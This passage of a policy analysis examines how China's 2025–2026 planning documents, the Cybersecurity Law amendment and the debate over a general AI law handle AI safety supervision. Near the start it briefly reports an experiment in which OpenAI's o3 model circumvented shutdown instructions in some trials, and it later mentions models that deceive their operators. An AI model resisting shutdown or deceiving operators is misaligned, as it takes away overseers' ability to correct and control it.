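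This is convincing for faults that customers notice and care about. It is less convincing when the harm falls on someone else or the danger comes from abilities that ordinary customers never see. The academy's researchers cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model got around instructions to shut down in 7 of 100 trials. A firm that uses AI to write advertisements is unlikely to choose its supplier on that basis, so a developer would need another reason to fix the problem.

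Some evidence suggests that the market is not providing one. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that the country's leading developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Several people at the conference partly blamed American chip restrictions, which they said left developers with less computing power for tests. Whatever the cause, developers who treat safety as compliance will do more only if the rules require more, and the Opinions added no such rules.

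### What officials have reason to count

The programme also depends on how local officials respond to it. Sheehan describes such plans as "call and response", in which the leadership announces a priority and officials across the country expect better performance marks and faster promotion for doing "something, anything" to advance it. After the 2017 AI plan, a police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Sheehan thinks many of the resulting projects were wasteful but that the campaign as a whole sped up the industry.

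One objection to the Opinions' targets is that a mayor who wants to impress superiors can report how many residents use AI devices or how many factories have installed agents, but has nothing comparable to report on safety. A careful delay would therefore look like poor performance. The early responses fit this worry. Chongqing's city government brought the 70% target forward to 2026. In December 2025 the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, completed a plan for factories. That plan, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), includes a promise to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, but its only promise on safety governance is to "comprehensively enhance" capabilities, in CSET's English translation.

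Chinese leaders know that officials overreact to such signals. In July 2025 Xi complained that local governments always proposed the same projects, in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025). The same article reports that the 2025 energy storage targets of 26 provinces added up to more than double the national one. Three days after the Opinions came out, Zhang Kailin of the NDRC promised to avoid "disorderly competition" and a "follow-the-crowd" approach, as Fortune (2025) reported. But both men were worried about duplication and wasted money, and neither warned officials against deploying AI before it was safe. The NDRC said at the same briefing that it would keep subsidising companies' computing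 power with vouchers, according to the South China Morning Post.

Sheehan's view of the targets complicates the objection. He considers them "more gestural than actual", since nobody can measure them as written, and a superior can hardly punish a mayor for missing a target that has no agreed meaning. That may not help much, because the mayor can then choose whichever measure gives the best figure. The signal to deploy AI would remain even without the percentages.

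A shortage of money may do more to restrain officials. Sheehan cites data showing that private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and local governments have lost much of their income from land sales. Singer adds that AI is harder to install than the payment and delivery apps of the Internet Plus years, since a hospital may need months or years to fit it into its work. Both doubt that the programme will achieve what the government wants, though Sheehan sees a case for optimism, partly because the Opinions give officials political cover for cheap experiments. The small scale of these experiments is good for safety, but an office that can barely afford the software is unlikely to pay for thorough testing.

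The difficulty of measuring safety could justify the lack of a safety target, but it does not explain why the safety clauses also lack dates and a responsible agency. The academy's researchers admit that risks such as false output and bias are hard to quantify and that the industry has no agreed safety benchmarks. A crude target might only encourage officials to count completed forms. The State Council could still have told the Cyberspace Administration to have a warning system running by 2027 without deciding how to measure safety, just as the agency can police political content without a percentage target.

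## What the October 2025 Recommendations say about AI

The CPC Central Committee (2025) adopted the AI Plus programme as part of its Recommendations for the next five-year plan, two months after the State Council published the AI Plus Opinions. The Recommendations have 61 numbered items, on subjects from grain to the armed forces. The Chinese text mentions artificial intelligence (人工智能) eight times, with six mentions in item 14 on "Digital China", one in item 24 on the Belt and Road, and one in item 50 on national security. Several other items affect AI without mentioning it.

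"Digital China" is the Party's label for its policies on data, networks and the digital economy. Item 14 is the last item in a chapter on self-reliance in science and technology. The Party wants self-reliance in order to develop "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. The only sentence on AI governance is therefore in a chapter about developing technology, nine chapters before the chapter on national security and public safety.

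### Item 14, sentence by sentence

Item 14 has six sentences in Chinese after its heading. The first two concern a national data market and the industrial internet, which connects factory machines to computer networks. The Party wants the data market to be open, shared and secure (安全, *anquan*), the only use of *anquan* in the item.

In the third sentence, the Party calls for faster innovation in AI and similar technologies, breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, and a more efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. In item 11, it also promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other fields. In item 10, it plans a national computing network and wants new infrastructure built somewhat ahead of demand (适度超前). None of these tasks comes with a condition about AI safety.

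The fourth sentence, on AI Plus, is about two and a half times as long as the one on governance. It begins with the order to implement the programme "across the board" (全面). AI is to change how scientists do research, a phrase the drafters copied word for word from Xi's April 2025 speech to the Political Bureau, as the Chinese readout confirms. The sentence then lists four areas to combine with AI: industry, culture, public wellbeing and social governance. The six areas in the AI Plus Opinions included consumption but not culture. The Recommendations also omit the State Council's 70% and 90% targets, as expected in a document that leaves most numbers to the Outline.

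In the official English translation, the Party next wants China to "strive to gain the edge in AI industrial application". The Chinese phrase (抢占……制高点) is stronger and means to seize the commanding heights, a military metaphor for taking high ground before a rival does. The sentence ends with AI "empowering" every trade and industry.

Both this sentence and the next use the word "governance" (治理). In "social governance", officials use AI to manage society, for example to run cities or settle disputes, whereas "AI governance" means governing AI itself. An official who reports progress on AI and governance could mean either.

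In the fifth sentence, the Party calls for strengthening AI governance and improving the related laws and regulations, policies and systems, rules for applying AI, and ethical norms (加强人工智能治理，完善相关法律法规、政策制度、应用规范、伦理准则). The verbs are "strengthen" and "improve" rather than "establish", so the drafters evidently thought some AI governance already existed.

The four kinds of instrument differ greatly in force. A company that breaks a law can face a fine or closure, while an ethical code binds it only as far as a regulator, or the company itself, chooses to enforce it. The Committee listed all four without stating a preference, setting a deadline or naming a responsible body. It gave no deadline or responsible body for AI Plus either, so the vagueness is not limited to governance. The call for "relevant" (相关) laws is loose enough that legislators could respond by writing a law on AI or by amending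 laws on other subjects.

The 2025 sentence contains neither "safety" nor "supervision", but it shares the word 制度 ("system") with the July 2024 order for an AI safety supervision system. In 2025 the word appears in 政策制度, "policies and systems". A ministry could argue that the unfinished supervision system is one of the systems it must now improve, but 政策制度 is so general that the argument would have to rest on the 2024 document.

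The list of four instruments also comes from Xi's April speech, where it appeared alongside his calls for better supervision of AI and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Recommendations keep the list but omit those calls. Lack of space may be part of the reason, since all of digital policy had to fit into six sentences. Yet the Recommendations include Xi's phrase about scientific research, and "AI governance and supervision" would have added only a few more characters.

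The Chinese sentences on AI contain no equivalent of "should", "must" or "also". The CPC Central Committee's translators used "should" for innovation and AI Plus but wrote that China "must also strengthen governance over AI", which may lead readers of the official English to think that governance was especially urgent. The translators used "must" in the same way for population ageing and the property market, so they may simply have been varying their English.

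### "Improve supervision" of what?

The last sentence of item 14 is 完善监管，推动平台经济创新和健康发展, literally "improve supervision, promote the innovative and healthy development of the platform economy". In the official English, the Party is to "conduct sound regulation of the platform economy". The platform economy consists of online marketplaces, delivery apps and other services that bring buyers and sellers together.

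In the Chinese text, however, the Party calls for better supervision directly after the sentence on AI governance without naming what should be supervised. Chinese policy writing often leaves out an object that the context supplies, and here the object could be platforms, AI or the whole digital economy. This phrase is a reasonable place to start looking for a trace of the AI safety supervision system in the Recommendations.

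The official translation is nevertheless the better reading. The phrase is separated from AI governance by a full stop but from the platform economy only by a comma, and a reader of Chinese would normally take the two halves of the sentence as one task. Soon afterwards, the leadership's economic plans for 2026, reprinted in an official study reader, also treated platforms separately, placing AI governance under innovation and relations between platform companies, their merchants and their workers under market reform.

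Even on this reading, officials who supervise platforms will deal with some of China's main AI developers, because companies such as Alibaba run platforms and develop AI. But they would be examining how the company treats merchants, couriers and competitors, which they could do well without testing a model. The phrase gives a regulator who already wants to supervise AI more closely some justification for doing so, but it does not instruct regulators to do so.

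The Recommendations refer freely to supervision (监管). The word occurs more than a dozen times, usually with a clear object, such as finance, product quality, public hospitals or major military projects. The exact phrase "safety supervision" (安全监管) appears once, in item 40, for the mechanisms that protect social security funds.

Two other items are even closer to the 2024 wording. In item 45 the Party calls for faster implementation of a supervision system (监管制度) for fixed sources of pollution, with emission permits at its core. In item 41 it wants to "establish" (建立) a safety management system for housing that covers a building's whole life. A five-year planning document can therefore call for supervision and safety systems, and the pollution clause specifies both the target and the main instrument in one short sentence. The Recommendations include such systems for pollution and housing but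 not for AI, so the type of document alone cannot explain the omission.

### AI outside the Digital China item

Six more passages, spread over six chapters, bear on AI or on technologies that include it.

| Item | Subject | Technology | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Industries of the future | Embodied intelligence | Turn it into a source of growth; explore market rules and new methods of supervision |
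| 12 | Scientific and industrial innovation | None named | Strengthen law, ethics, integrity and safety in science |
| 24 | Belt and Road | AI | Open new areas of cooperation |
| 37 | Employment | "New technologies" | Assess, monitor and warn of effects on jobs |
| 50 | National security | AI | Build up the state's security capacity |
| 53 | Armed forces | Unmanned, intelligent forces | Develop them faster, along with the means to counter them |

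Item 8 is the only place in the Recommendations where supervision clearly applies to a form of AI, embodied intelligence (具身智能), which acts through a physical body such as a robot. The Party wants to explore "market regulation rules" for six future industries, including embodied intelligence, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces, and to "introduce new regulation methods" (创新监管方式). The new methods could be strict, such as tests before a robot may work in a nursing home, or lenient, such as trial zones where ordinary rules do not apply.

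The surrounding text suggests lenient regulation. The industries are meant to become new drivers of growth, and the next clauses are about venture capital and sharing the risk that investors lose money. In item 9 the Party pairs regulatory reform with opening up the service sector. A regulator reading the chapter would probably conclude that its job was to keep rules written for old products from holding back new ones. That can be sensible, since a rule for industrial robots may make little sense for household ones, but it is different from an order to prevent accidents.

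In item 12 the Party promises to strengthen "the rule of law, ethics, integrity, and security" (*anquan* again) in science and technology. This applies to a national AI laboratory as well as to a virology institute. The drafters placed the promise at the end of a paragraph about young scientists and bringing research to market, and did not specify how it would be carried out. Cao (2026), in the China Daily article *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, mentions the sentence together with the one on AI governance. Experts whom Cao consulted argued that stronger law in this field was crucial for fostering innovation.

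The Belt and Road clause, which is about business and exchange, lists AI alongside green development, health, tourism and agriculture. Earlier in the same item, the Party wants closer links in "rules and standards" with partner countries, which could in time include standards for AI. Item 60, on foreign policy, names four of China's global initiatives, on development, security, civilisation and governance, but leaves out the Global AI Governance Initiative.

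Item 37, on employment, has the most practical precaution of the six. It calls for better assessment of effects on employment, with monitoring and early warning, and for a response to the effects of new technologies and changes abroad. It does not name AI, but the AI Plus Opinions had already told officials to assess the risk to jobs. In April, Xi had wanted much the same methods for the technology itself. Item 37 applies them to unemployment, which Chinese leaders have long watched closely and statisticians know how to measure.

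Item 50 is the only one that combines AI with *anquan*, in the phrase "national security" (国家安全). The Party wants to build up national security capacity in ten "emerging domains": cyberspace, data, AI, biology, ecology, nuclear energy, outer space, the deep sea, the polar regions and low-altitude airspace. The item does not explain what capacity means in any of them. For AI, it might include defending Chinese models against theft, detecting foreign influence campaigns, using AI in intelligence work or dealing with a system that has gone out of control.

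Item 50 groups AI with fields such as the polar regions, the deep sea, biology and nuclear energy, which suggests a broad idea of state power. In the polar regions and the deep sea, "security" must largely mean China's ability to operate there and protect its interests, rather than product safety. In biology and nuclear energy, it could easily include accidents. A security agency could use item 50 to justify work on dangerous AI capabilities, which makes it the most useful part of the Recommendations for anyone worried about extreme risks. But the clause is about what the state can do, and it does not specify what developers must test, report or refrain from releasing.

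Elsewhere in item 50 the Party sets clearer priorities. It puts political security first, meaning above all the security of Party rule, and names real estate, local government debt, and small and medium-sized financial institutions as risks that officials must defuse. Item 51, on public safety, covers natural disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, but not AI, which the 2024 Decision had placed beside these subjects. In the same item the Party calls for a shift towards preventing harm in advance, a principle that would suit AI well.

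The chapter on the armed forces contains no restraint on AI. The Party wants to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and build an "intelligent military system", and it does not mention human control over weapons. Item 54 provides for supervision of major military projects, but the passage concerns budgets and procurement. The AI rules of 2022 and 2023 deal with services offered to the public, so neither they nor the Recommendations offer much guidance on how a military developer should manage the risks.

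The Recommendations also repeatedly use 数智, a contraction of "digital and intelligent", when calling for new technology in manufacturing, services, infrastructure, culture and health care. Counting only 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") therefore somewhat understates how much more they emphasize deployment than governance. The Party's familiar concern with online content continues in the chapter on culture, which calls for better management of that content, guidance for games and video, and protection for minors, but does not single out text or images made by AI.

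### Coordinating development and security

Item 5 sets out six principles for the whole plan period, which officials can use to reconcile these tasks. The last is 统筹发展和安全, usually translated as "coordinating development and security". The verb 统筹 means to plan several things together as parts of a whole. The official English heading, "Ensuring both development and security", makes the outcome sound more certain than the Chinese does.

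Under this principle, the Recommendations call for China to consolidate security as it develops and to pursue development in a secure environment. They also call for "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), which means working out the worst that could happen and making sure to avoid it. They say China should prevent and defuse all kinds of risk, make the economy and society more resilient, and use a new security architecture to safeguard the new pattern of development. Xi (2025), in *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee*, added that security is a prerequisite for development and that development guarantees security. He expected ensuring both to become much harder over the next five years because uncertainties would increase.

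An official who follows the principle cannot dismiss safety as a luxury for rich countries, put it off until an industry has matured, or close down a promising industry just because it carries some risk. Bottom-line thinking gives a further reason for precaution when the worst case is very bad, as it seems to be for several of the AI risks that TC260 listed in 2024, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

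The two aims, development and security, can conflict. Suppose a Chinese developer has a model that passes the usual content tests but is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Manufacturers want to use it immediately, and the testers want three more months. Two officials could accurately quote the same principle to support opposite decisions. One could argue for delay on the ground that development requires a secure environment. The other could argue for release, with fixes to follow, on the ground that China consolidates security in the course of development, and could add that a delay would make the country less secure by letting foreign competitors pull ahead.

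Other parts of the Recommendations also affect the balance between development and security, but in different directions. Item 4, which sets out the guiding philosophy, keeps economic development as the "central task", while item 50 makes political security the top priority within national security. Together, they make it fairly clear that commercial value would not excuse a chatbot that criticises the Party, but much less clear how to treat a model that helps hackers or deceives its operators. This is consistent with earlier enforcement, in which the internet regulator was stricter about political content than about other duties.

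The Recommendations give no rule for resolving conflicts, so much depends on who decides. The first of the six principles is the Party's overall leadership, so in theory officials should refer hard cases upward until they reach someone with enough authority to decide. That may work for a famous company or a national emergency, but it is a poor way for hospitals, factories and local governments to make routine decisions about thousands of AI products. If the Recommendations had included a supervision system with thresholds and tests, officials would not have had to argue each case from first principles.

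Item 5 also contains a principle on the market and the state that bears on supervision. The Party wants an economic order that is both lively and well managed (既"放得活"又"管得好"). As with development and security, the Recommendations pair two goals without specifying how to trade one off against the other. Such phrases are common in Party documents, which have to guide very different ministries and regions. Officials can learn from them which goals they may not ignore, but much less about what to give up when those goals conflict.

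### How officials explained the text

The communiqué, the first public account of the plenum, does not mention AI. It shortens item 14 to "advance the Digital China initiative", which leaves out both AI deployment and AI governance, so the omission is weak evidence about either. The communiqué does give detailed instructions on other kinds of safety, including strictly applying supervision systems to prevent major accidents and supervising food and drugs more closely along the whole supply chain, but these appear in a passage about work for the rest of 2025.

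Xi's speeches to the plenum add nothing on AI governance. His explanation to the plenum does not mention AI, even under the heading of development and security. He warned officials against rushing into new quality productive forces without the resources to support them. In a second speech, printed in the study reader, he repeated the warning and the formula about development and security, again without mentioning AI. He was concerned about waste and unsuitable projects, as he had been when he criticised local AI schemes in July 2025.

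Yin Hejun, the science minister, was more forthcoming at the Central Committee's press conference on 24 October, four days before the full text came out. According to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *15th Five-Year Plan” Recommendations Clarify Priorities for the Information and Communications Industry* (2025), he first described China's progress, including more than 4,500 AI companies by the end of 2024. He then named four areas of work for 2026 to 2030:

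- basic research and core technology, including new algorithms and high-performance chips
- AI Plus
- AI governance
- international cooperation

On governance, Yin repeated the list of laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines almost word for word, and said the aim was a "sound and comprehensive governance system". This goes slightly further than the Recommendations, since a system implies that the pieces should fit together. In the newspaper's account, he did not mention safety or supervision. As minister of science, he is not the obvious person to discuss enforcement, because the main binding rules on AI come from the internet regulator.

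His fourth area went further beyond item 14. Yin wanted AI to become a global public good and countries to build a global governance framework together. This was already Chinese policy and evidently remained so, despite being absent from the Recommendations. The same could be true of domestic safety supervision, so an omission from the text does not necessarily mean that policy has changed.

Wu Dong, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, discussed AI in the new plan period at a forum on frontier AI models in November. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025), a China Daily report, summarises him as saying that China would continue to prioritise AI development through basic research, industrial growth and wider use. Wu added that innovation must advance together with responsibility, which would take sound governance, reliable data and professional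 expertise. His opening emphasis on development is striking because his agency polices chatbots. However, Li's summary is short, and the forum was part of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a showcase for Chinese technology and an unsuitable setting for a speech on penalties.

At the same event, Lu Wei, vice-chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China, argued more strongly for safety, calling AI security "the lifeline of development" and warning that risks were becoming more complex as AI moved into the physical world. As evidence of progress, he cited version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published a month before the plenum, which he described as a move from reactive regulation to proactive governance. Li does not report him citing the Recommendations on this point. Specialists were apparently learning more about how China would manage AI risks from a voluntary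 technical framework than from the country's highest planning document.

State media gave most of their attention to deployment. Xinhua's *China moves forward with its "AI Plus" initiative* (2025) described the programme as gathering steam and a key priority for development. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Why Should the “AI Plus” Initiative Be Fully Implemented?* (2025) is an official explainer on item 14. It opens by quoting the Party's instructions on AI Plus, but the quotation ends just before the sentence on governance. The 2024 study guide had devoted a whole question to why China needed an AI safety supervision system. In the 2025 explainer, the authorities chose to explain how widely to use AI, though one explainer cannot establish that they had stopped asking the earlier question.

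The leadership returned to both subjects at the Central Economic Work Conference on 10 and 11 December, where it set the tasks for 2026. The summary in the study reader has one line on AI, under the task of fostering new sources of growth: expand AI Plus and improve AI governance (完善人工智能治理). A separate task on preventing risk deals with the housing market and local government debt.

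## The 2025 Cybersecurity Law amendment and the question of a general AI law

On 28 October 2025, within a week of the plenum, the NPC's Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. The article applies the words "safety supervision" to AI, which the Recommendations, published in full the same day, never do. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first change to the 2016 law, which is the core of China's legislation on network security, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

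### The wording of Article 20

In the first paragraph of the new Article 20, the state undertakes six tasks. In the order given by CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation, they are to:

- support basic AI research and the development of key technologies such as algorithms
- build infrastructure such as training data and computing power
- improve ethical norms
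- strengthen risk monitoring and assessment
- strengthen safety supervision
- promote the application and healthy development of AI

The second paragraph supports new ways of managing cybersecurity and the use of AI to protect networks.

CSET translates the fifth task as "security supervision", while Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* translates it as "safety supervision". The Party used the same Chinese term, 安全监管, in July 2024, when it ordered that a supervision system be established. The legislators did not carry out that order. They wrote "strengthen" (加强) instead of "establish", and did not mention a system (制度) in the article. Like Xi in April 2025, they treated AI supervision as something that already existed.

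The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which revises bills between readings, proposed adding the article after the Standing Committee had reviewed the draft once. The committee explained in its report, which Geopolitechs translates, that some legislators, local authorities and members of the public had wanted the law to respond to the rapid development of AI.

CISTEC (2025), a Japanese centre for export-control information, presented the article as putting the Recommendations into effect. The dates make this doubtful. The committee did not record when it wrote the AI article, but it went through the draft line by line on 28 September, with officials from the Cyberspace Administration present, and met again on 15 October, five days before the plenum opened. Both texts may instead draw on Xi's speech in April, in which he called for ethical standards, risk monitoring and better supervision.

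The amendment's wording on AI changed after the plenum. In its report of 24 October, the day after the plenum closed, the committee proposed to promote the "healthy development" of AI. The version legislators adopted four days later also promotes its "application". The committee had proposed to "innovate and enhance" safety supervision, but the final text refers only to strengthening it. The first change fits the plenum's support for AI Plus, but both are small enough to be ordinary editing.

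### What the article obliges anyone to do

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is declaratory, meaning that it announces what the state favours. Article 23, on protecting networks, imposes an enforceable duty, which requires particular people to do something and lets an authority punish them if they fail.

| | Article 20 (AI) | Article 23 (network protection) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | "The state" | Network operators |
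| What they must do | Support, build, improve, strengthen and promote | Appoint people responsible for security, guard against intrusion, keep network logs for at least six months |
| Penalty for failure | None | Warnings and fines |
| Who enforces it | No agency named | The authorities responsible for each field |

Fines for neglecting network protection start at 10,000 yuan and can reach 10 million (about $1.5 million) if, for example, critical infrastructure loses its main functions. The penalty provisions for companies list the articles they enforce, and Article 20 is not among them. Legislators rewrote much of the penalty chapter in the same amendment, so they could easily have attached a fine to AI safety. They put Article 20 in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, beside articles on technical standards, public investment and education.

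Article 20 also gives no agency new powers. Under Article 9, the Cyberspace Administration coordinates cybersecurity supervision, while the telecommunications regulator, the police and other departments supervise their own fields. The Cyberspace Administration therefore has the best claim to any supervision that Article 20 calls for, but its power to inspect a model or delay its release would have to come from another provision.

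Other parts of the law do bind AI companies. A chatbot is an online service, and under Article 24 a provider that discovers "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in its product must act at once, inform users and report the problem. If a chatbot leaked its users' conversations, the authorities could punish a provider that ignored the fault. It is much less clear that they could punish a provider whose model gave accurate instructions for making a pathogen. An ambitious regulator might try to treat that as one of the "other risks", but the article was written for faults in software and networks.

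Although Article 20 is declaratory, ministries writing AI rules in 2026 could cite it as part of their legal basis. They need one because China's Legislation Law bars a ministry from adding to companies' duties without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily (2026) that the article provided a solid legal foundation for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. The word "foundation" is roughly accurate, since the rules themselves have to be set elsewhere.

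Press coverage suggested that the law's new AI article had broader significance. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) described it as a framework for ensuring the safety and development of AI. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described the amendment as part of a shift towards regulating AI sector by sector, which raised the question of what had happened to the single AI law the government had once planned.

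### The general AI law, from 2023 to November 2026

The State Council announced in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, that it would work towards an AI law (DigiChina, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, 2023). That August, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published their own draft (in English in DigiChina, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, 2023). They proposed a national AI office and permits for AI in listed higher-risk uses. This was much closer to a supervision system than anything in Article 20, but it had no official status.

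The State Council kept a draft AI law in its annual legislative plan for 2024. In 2025 it dropped the draft from the plan and promised only to advance legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. When the Fourth Plenum called for better AI laws that October, the government no longer had a named AI bill.

In March 2026 the NPC Standing Committee promised to "strengthen research on legislation in artificial intelligence and other sectors", as translated in China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) found the wording practically the same as in the previous year's report, except that AI now had its own sentence. It concluded that a comprehensive law was not imminent and that legislators would probably keep adding AI provisions to existing laws.

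The justice minister, He Rong, sounded more urgent three days later. She said China would accelerate research on legislation for AI and the low-altitude economy (drones and similar aircraft), according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). The newsletter translated her pledge as "accelerate research and legislation", which would commit her to producing a law. The Chinese wording that Caixin later quoted (加快研究人工智能等领域立法) supports Xinhua's version, in which she promised only faster research.

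Both legislative plans for 2026 came out on 11 May. The State Council's plan went further than the previous year's by calling for faster "comprehensive" (综合性) legislation on AI, which brought back the general law under a looser name. It also called for better laws on data, computing power, algorithms, cybersecurity, supply chains and the main uses of AI, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

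AI legislation has low priority in the NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan, which lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first reading. AI comes after all of them, near the end of a paragraph on preparatory projects. In that paragraph, the committee asks "relevant parties" to speed up research and drafting, and says it will schedule a review only if circumstances allow (视情安排审议). Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), a short summary of both plans, omits AI.

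A bill low on the list can still move quickly. The plan allows the committee to take up other bills that Party decisions require, and NPC Observer reports that a law to promote private business was fast-tracked even though the committee had left it out of its five-year plan. A law against cyberbullying, which is next to AI on the preparatory list, also moved quickly. AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 29 July that covers abuse carried out with AI. The government had published no comparable draft of a general AI law.

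Officials nevertheless kept promising a general AI law. On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the NDRC, China's planning ministry, said the ministry would speed up work on the "AI Law" (人工智能法), using the name the State Council had dropped. *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, adds that he wanted stronger risk monitoring and a response to AI's effects on the economy and jobs. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, along with safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

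Three days after Wang spoke, the Standing Committee ended its November session. It ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed several laws, none of them on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The corruption law was one of the seven laws the 2024 Decision had named, and legislators passed it less than three months after its first reading in August. Legislators can evidently move fast when the Party has asked for a specific law and officials have a draft ready. For AI, the Party had asked for a supervision system but not a specific law, and no bill had reached the legislature.

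The NDRC has become a prominent advocate of the law, which may also matter. It coordinates AI Plus, so it has reasons to want clear rules on data and liability that would help companies sell AI, whether or not the law tightened supervision of the most capable models.

### One law or many narrow rules

Chinese lawmakers call the alternative "small, quick and nimble" (小快灵) legislation, which deals with one problem at a time. China Central Television (2026) reported that Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, praised this method at a press conference in late May for letting the government respond quickly. At the same event, she promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, so the ministry does not regard the two approaches as incompatible.

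Zhi gave Legal Daily the fullest case for starting with narrow rules. He argued that such rules had already worked against practical problems, including the misuse of facial recognition, and that AI has such varied uses that a single law covering them all might end up as a set of empty principles. He added that court cases and local experiments would meanwhile give national legislators evidence on which to base a unified law later.

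A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which He Rong presented to legislators in August 2026, illustrates his second argument. Under the draft, a self-driving car would have to pass a test of its ability to follow traffic rules before going on the road. If the car then broke those rules, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the offence, according to People's Daily (2026). Article 20 specifies no such test, responsible company or consequences. Legislators could write these requirements for cars because they know what a car is supposed to do and the police already enforce traffic law.

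The same approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which might both write advertisements and find weaknesses in a power company's software. A transport or health ministry can test AI for its own field, but no such ministry is clearly responsible for a dangerous ability that developers could discover before the model is used in any field. The 2023 rules on generative AI do not fill this gap, since they cover only services offered to the public.

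Supporters of a broader law mostly make a different argument, about authority and the division of labour. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that legislation should concentrate on an overall framework that identifies the social values and rights everyone in the industry must respect, and settles who has the power to decide each kind of question and by what procedure. Wang likewise wants the law to supply the "beams and pillars" (四梁八柱) of the legal system for AI. A broader law that gave one agency responsibility for the most capable models would fix one of Article 20's main defects.

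Zhi accepts part of this argument. He would move existing requirements on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-level law, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. He also wants legislators to divide liability clearly among developers, providers and users. He listed these among the priorities for the next three to five years, a period that includes the Party's 2029 deadline.

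He is more cautious about when to pass a general law. In his view, legislators should first understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the current rules work in practice. These conditions are sensible, but the first could justify waiting indefinitely, since the technology changes faster than legislatures usually act. A law could instead name the responsible agency and define its powers, while leaving technical thresholds to regulations that officials can revise more easily.

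Local governments are providing some of the experience that Zhi wants. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Xinhua's magazine 瞭望, described local AI legislation as exploring the way towards more forward-looking "AI safety supervision laws and regulations" (AI安全监管法规制度). The state press was thus still using almost the same wording as the 2024 order two years later.

Neither camp is necessarily asking for strict rules. Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPC Standing Committee, told 环球时报 (2026) that legislators needed to balance regulating AI with safeguarding it. Zhi wants the law to emphasize innovation and to provide for "inclusive and prudent" supervision, regulatory sandboxes (trials under relaxed rules) and tolerance of mistakes. The State Council, too, still describes its project as legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. A general law along these lines could give China a regulator clearly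 responsible for AI while placing few demands on developers.

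## AI governance in the March 2026 Five-Year Plan

While the general AI law was still being prepared, the NPC approved the Outline, the full five-year plan, which expands the Recommendations' single sentence on AI governance into most of a section. The term "safety supervision" (安全监管) reappears, though not applied to AI by name, and the Outline also calls for a system to manage AI risks. Passages elsewhere in the plan cover model testing, AI's effects on jobs, and lighter rules for new industries.

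### From December to March

The leadership's statements over the winter contained little of this detail. At the December 2025 economic conference, Party leaders gave AI governance a single phrase, 完善人工智能治理 ("improve AI governance"). They also wanted officials to "better coordinate development and security" in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping Delivers Important Speech; Li Qiang Makes Concluding Speech* (2025). Premier Li Qiang repeated the phrase on AI governance in the government's annual work report to the NPC on 5 March 2026.

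They come last in a paragraph on the "smart economy", after AI agents, open-source communities, huge computing clusters, satellite internet and data. Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026) highlights the same paragraph's call for "large-scale commercial application of AI". The review of the previous year in Li's *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026) mentions AI as a field of research, a success for Chinese open-source models and a tool for industry.

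Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* says that no earlier work report had mentioned AI governance and that its inclusion might mean more regulation in 2026. This is a reasonable inference because the work report sets tasks for a single year, and ministries would want results to show by December. However, the mention was only eight characters long and did not specify what ministries should regulate.

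The NDRC was a little more specific in its own annual report, where it said it wanted to speed up work on "an AI safety risk prevention and control framework". A year earlier, it had mentioned only integrating safety and ethics into AI research and use. The Outline contains similar language.

At press conferences, industry minister Li Lecheng stressed safety and said that AI must remain under human control, while Zheng Shanjie of the NDRC cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

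### Chapter 14, clause by clause

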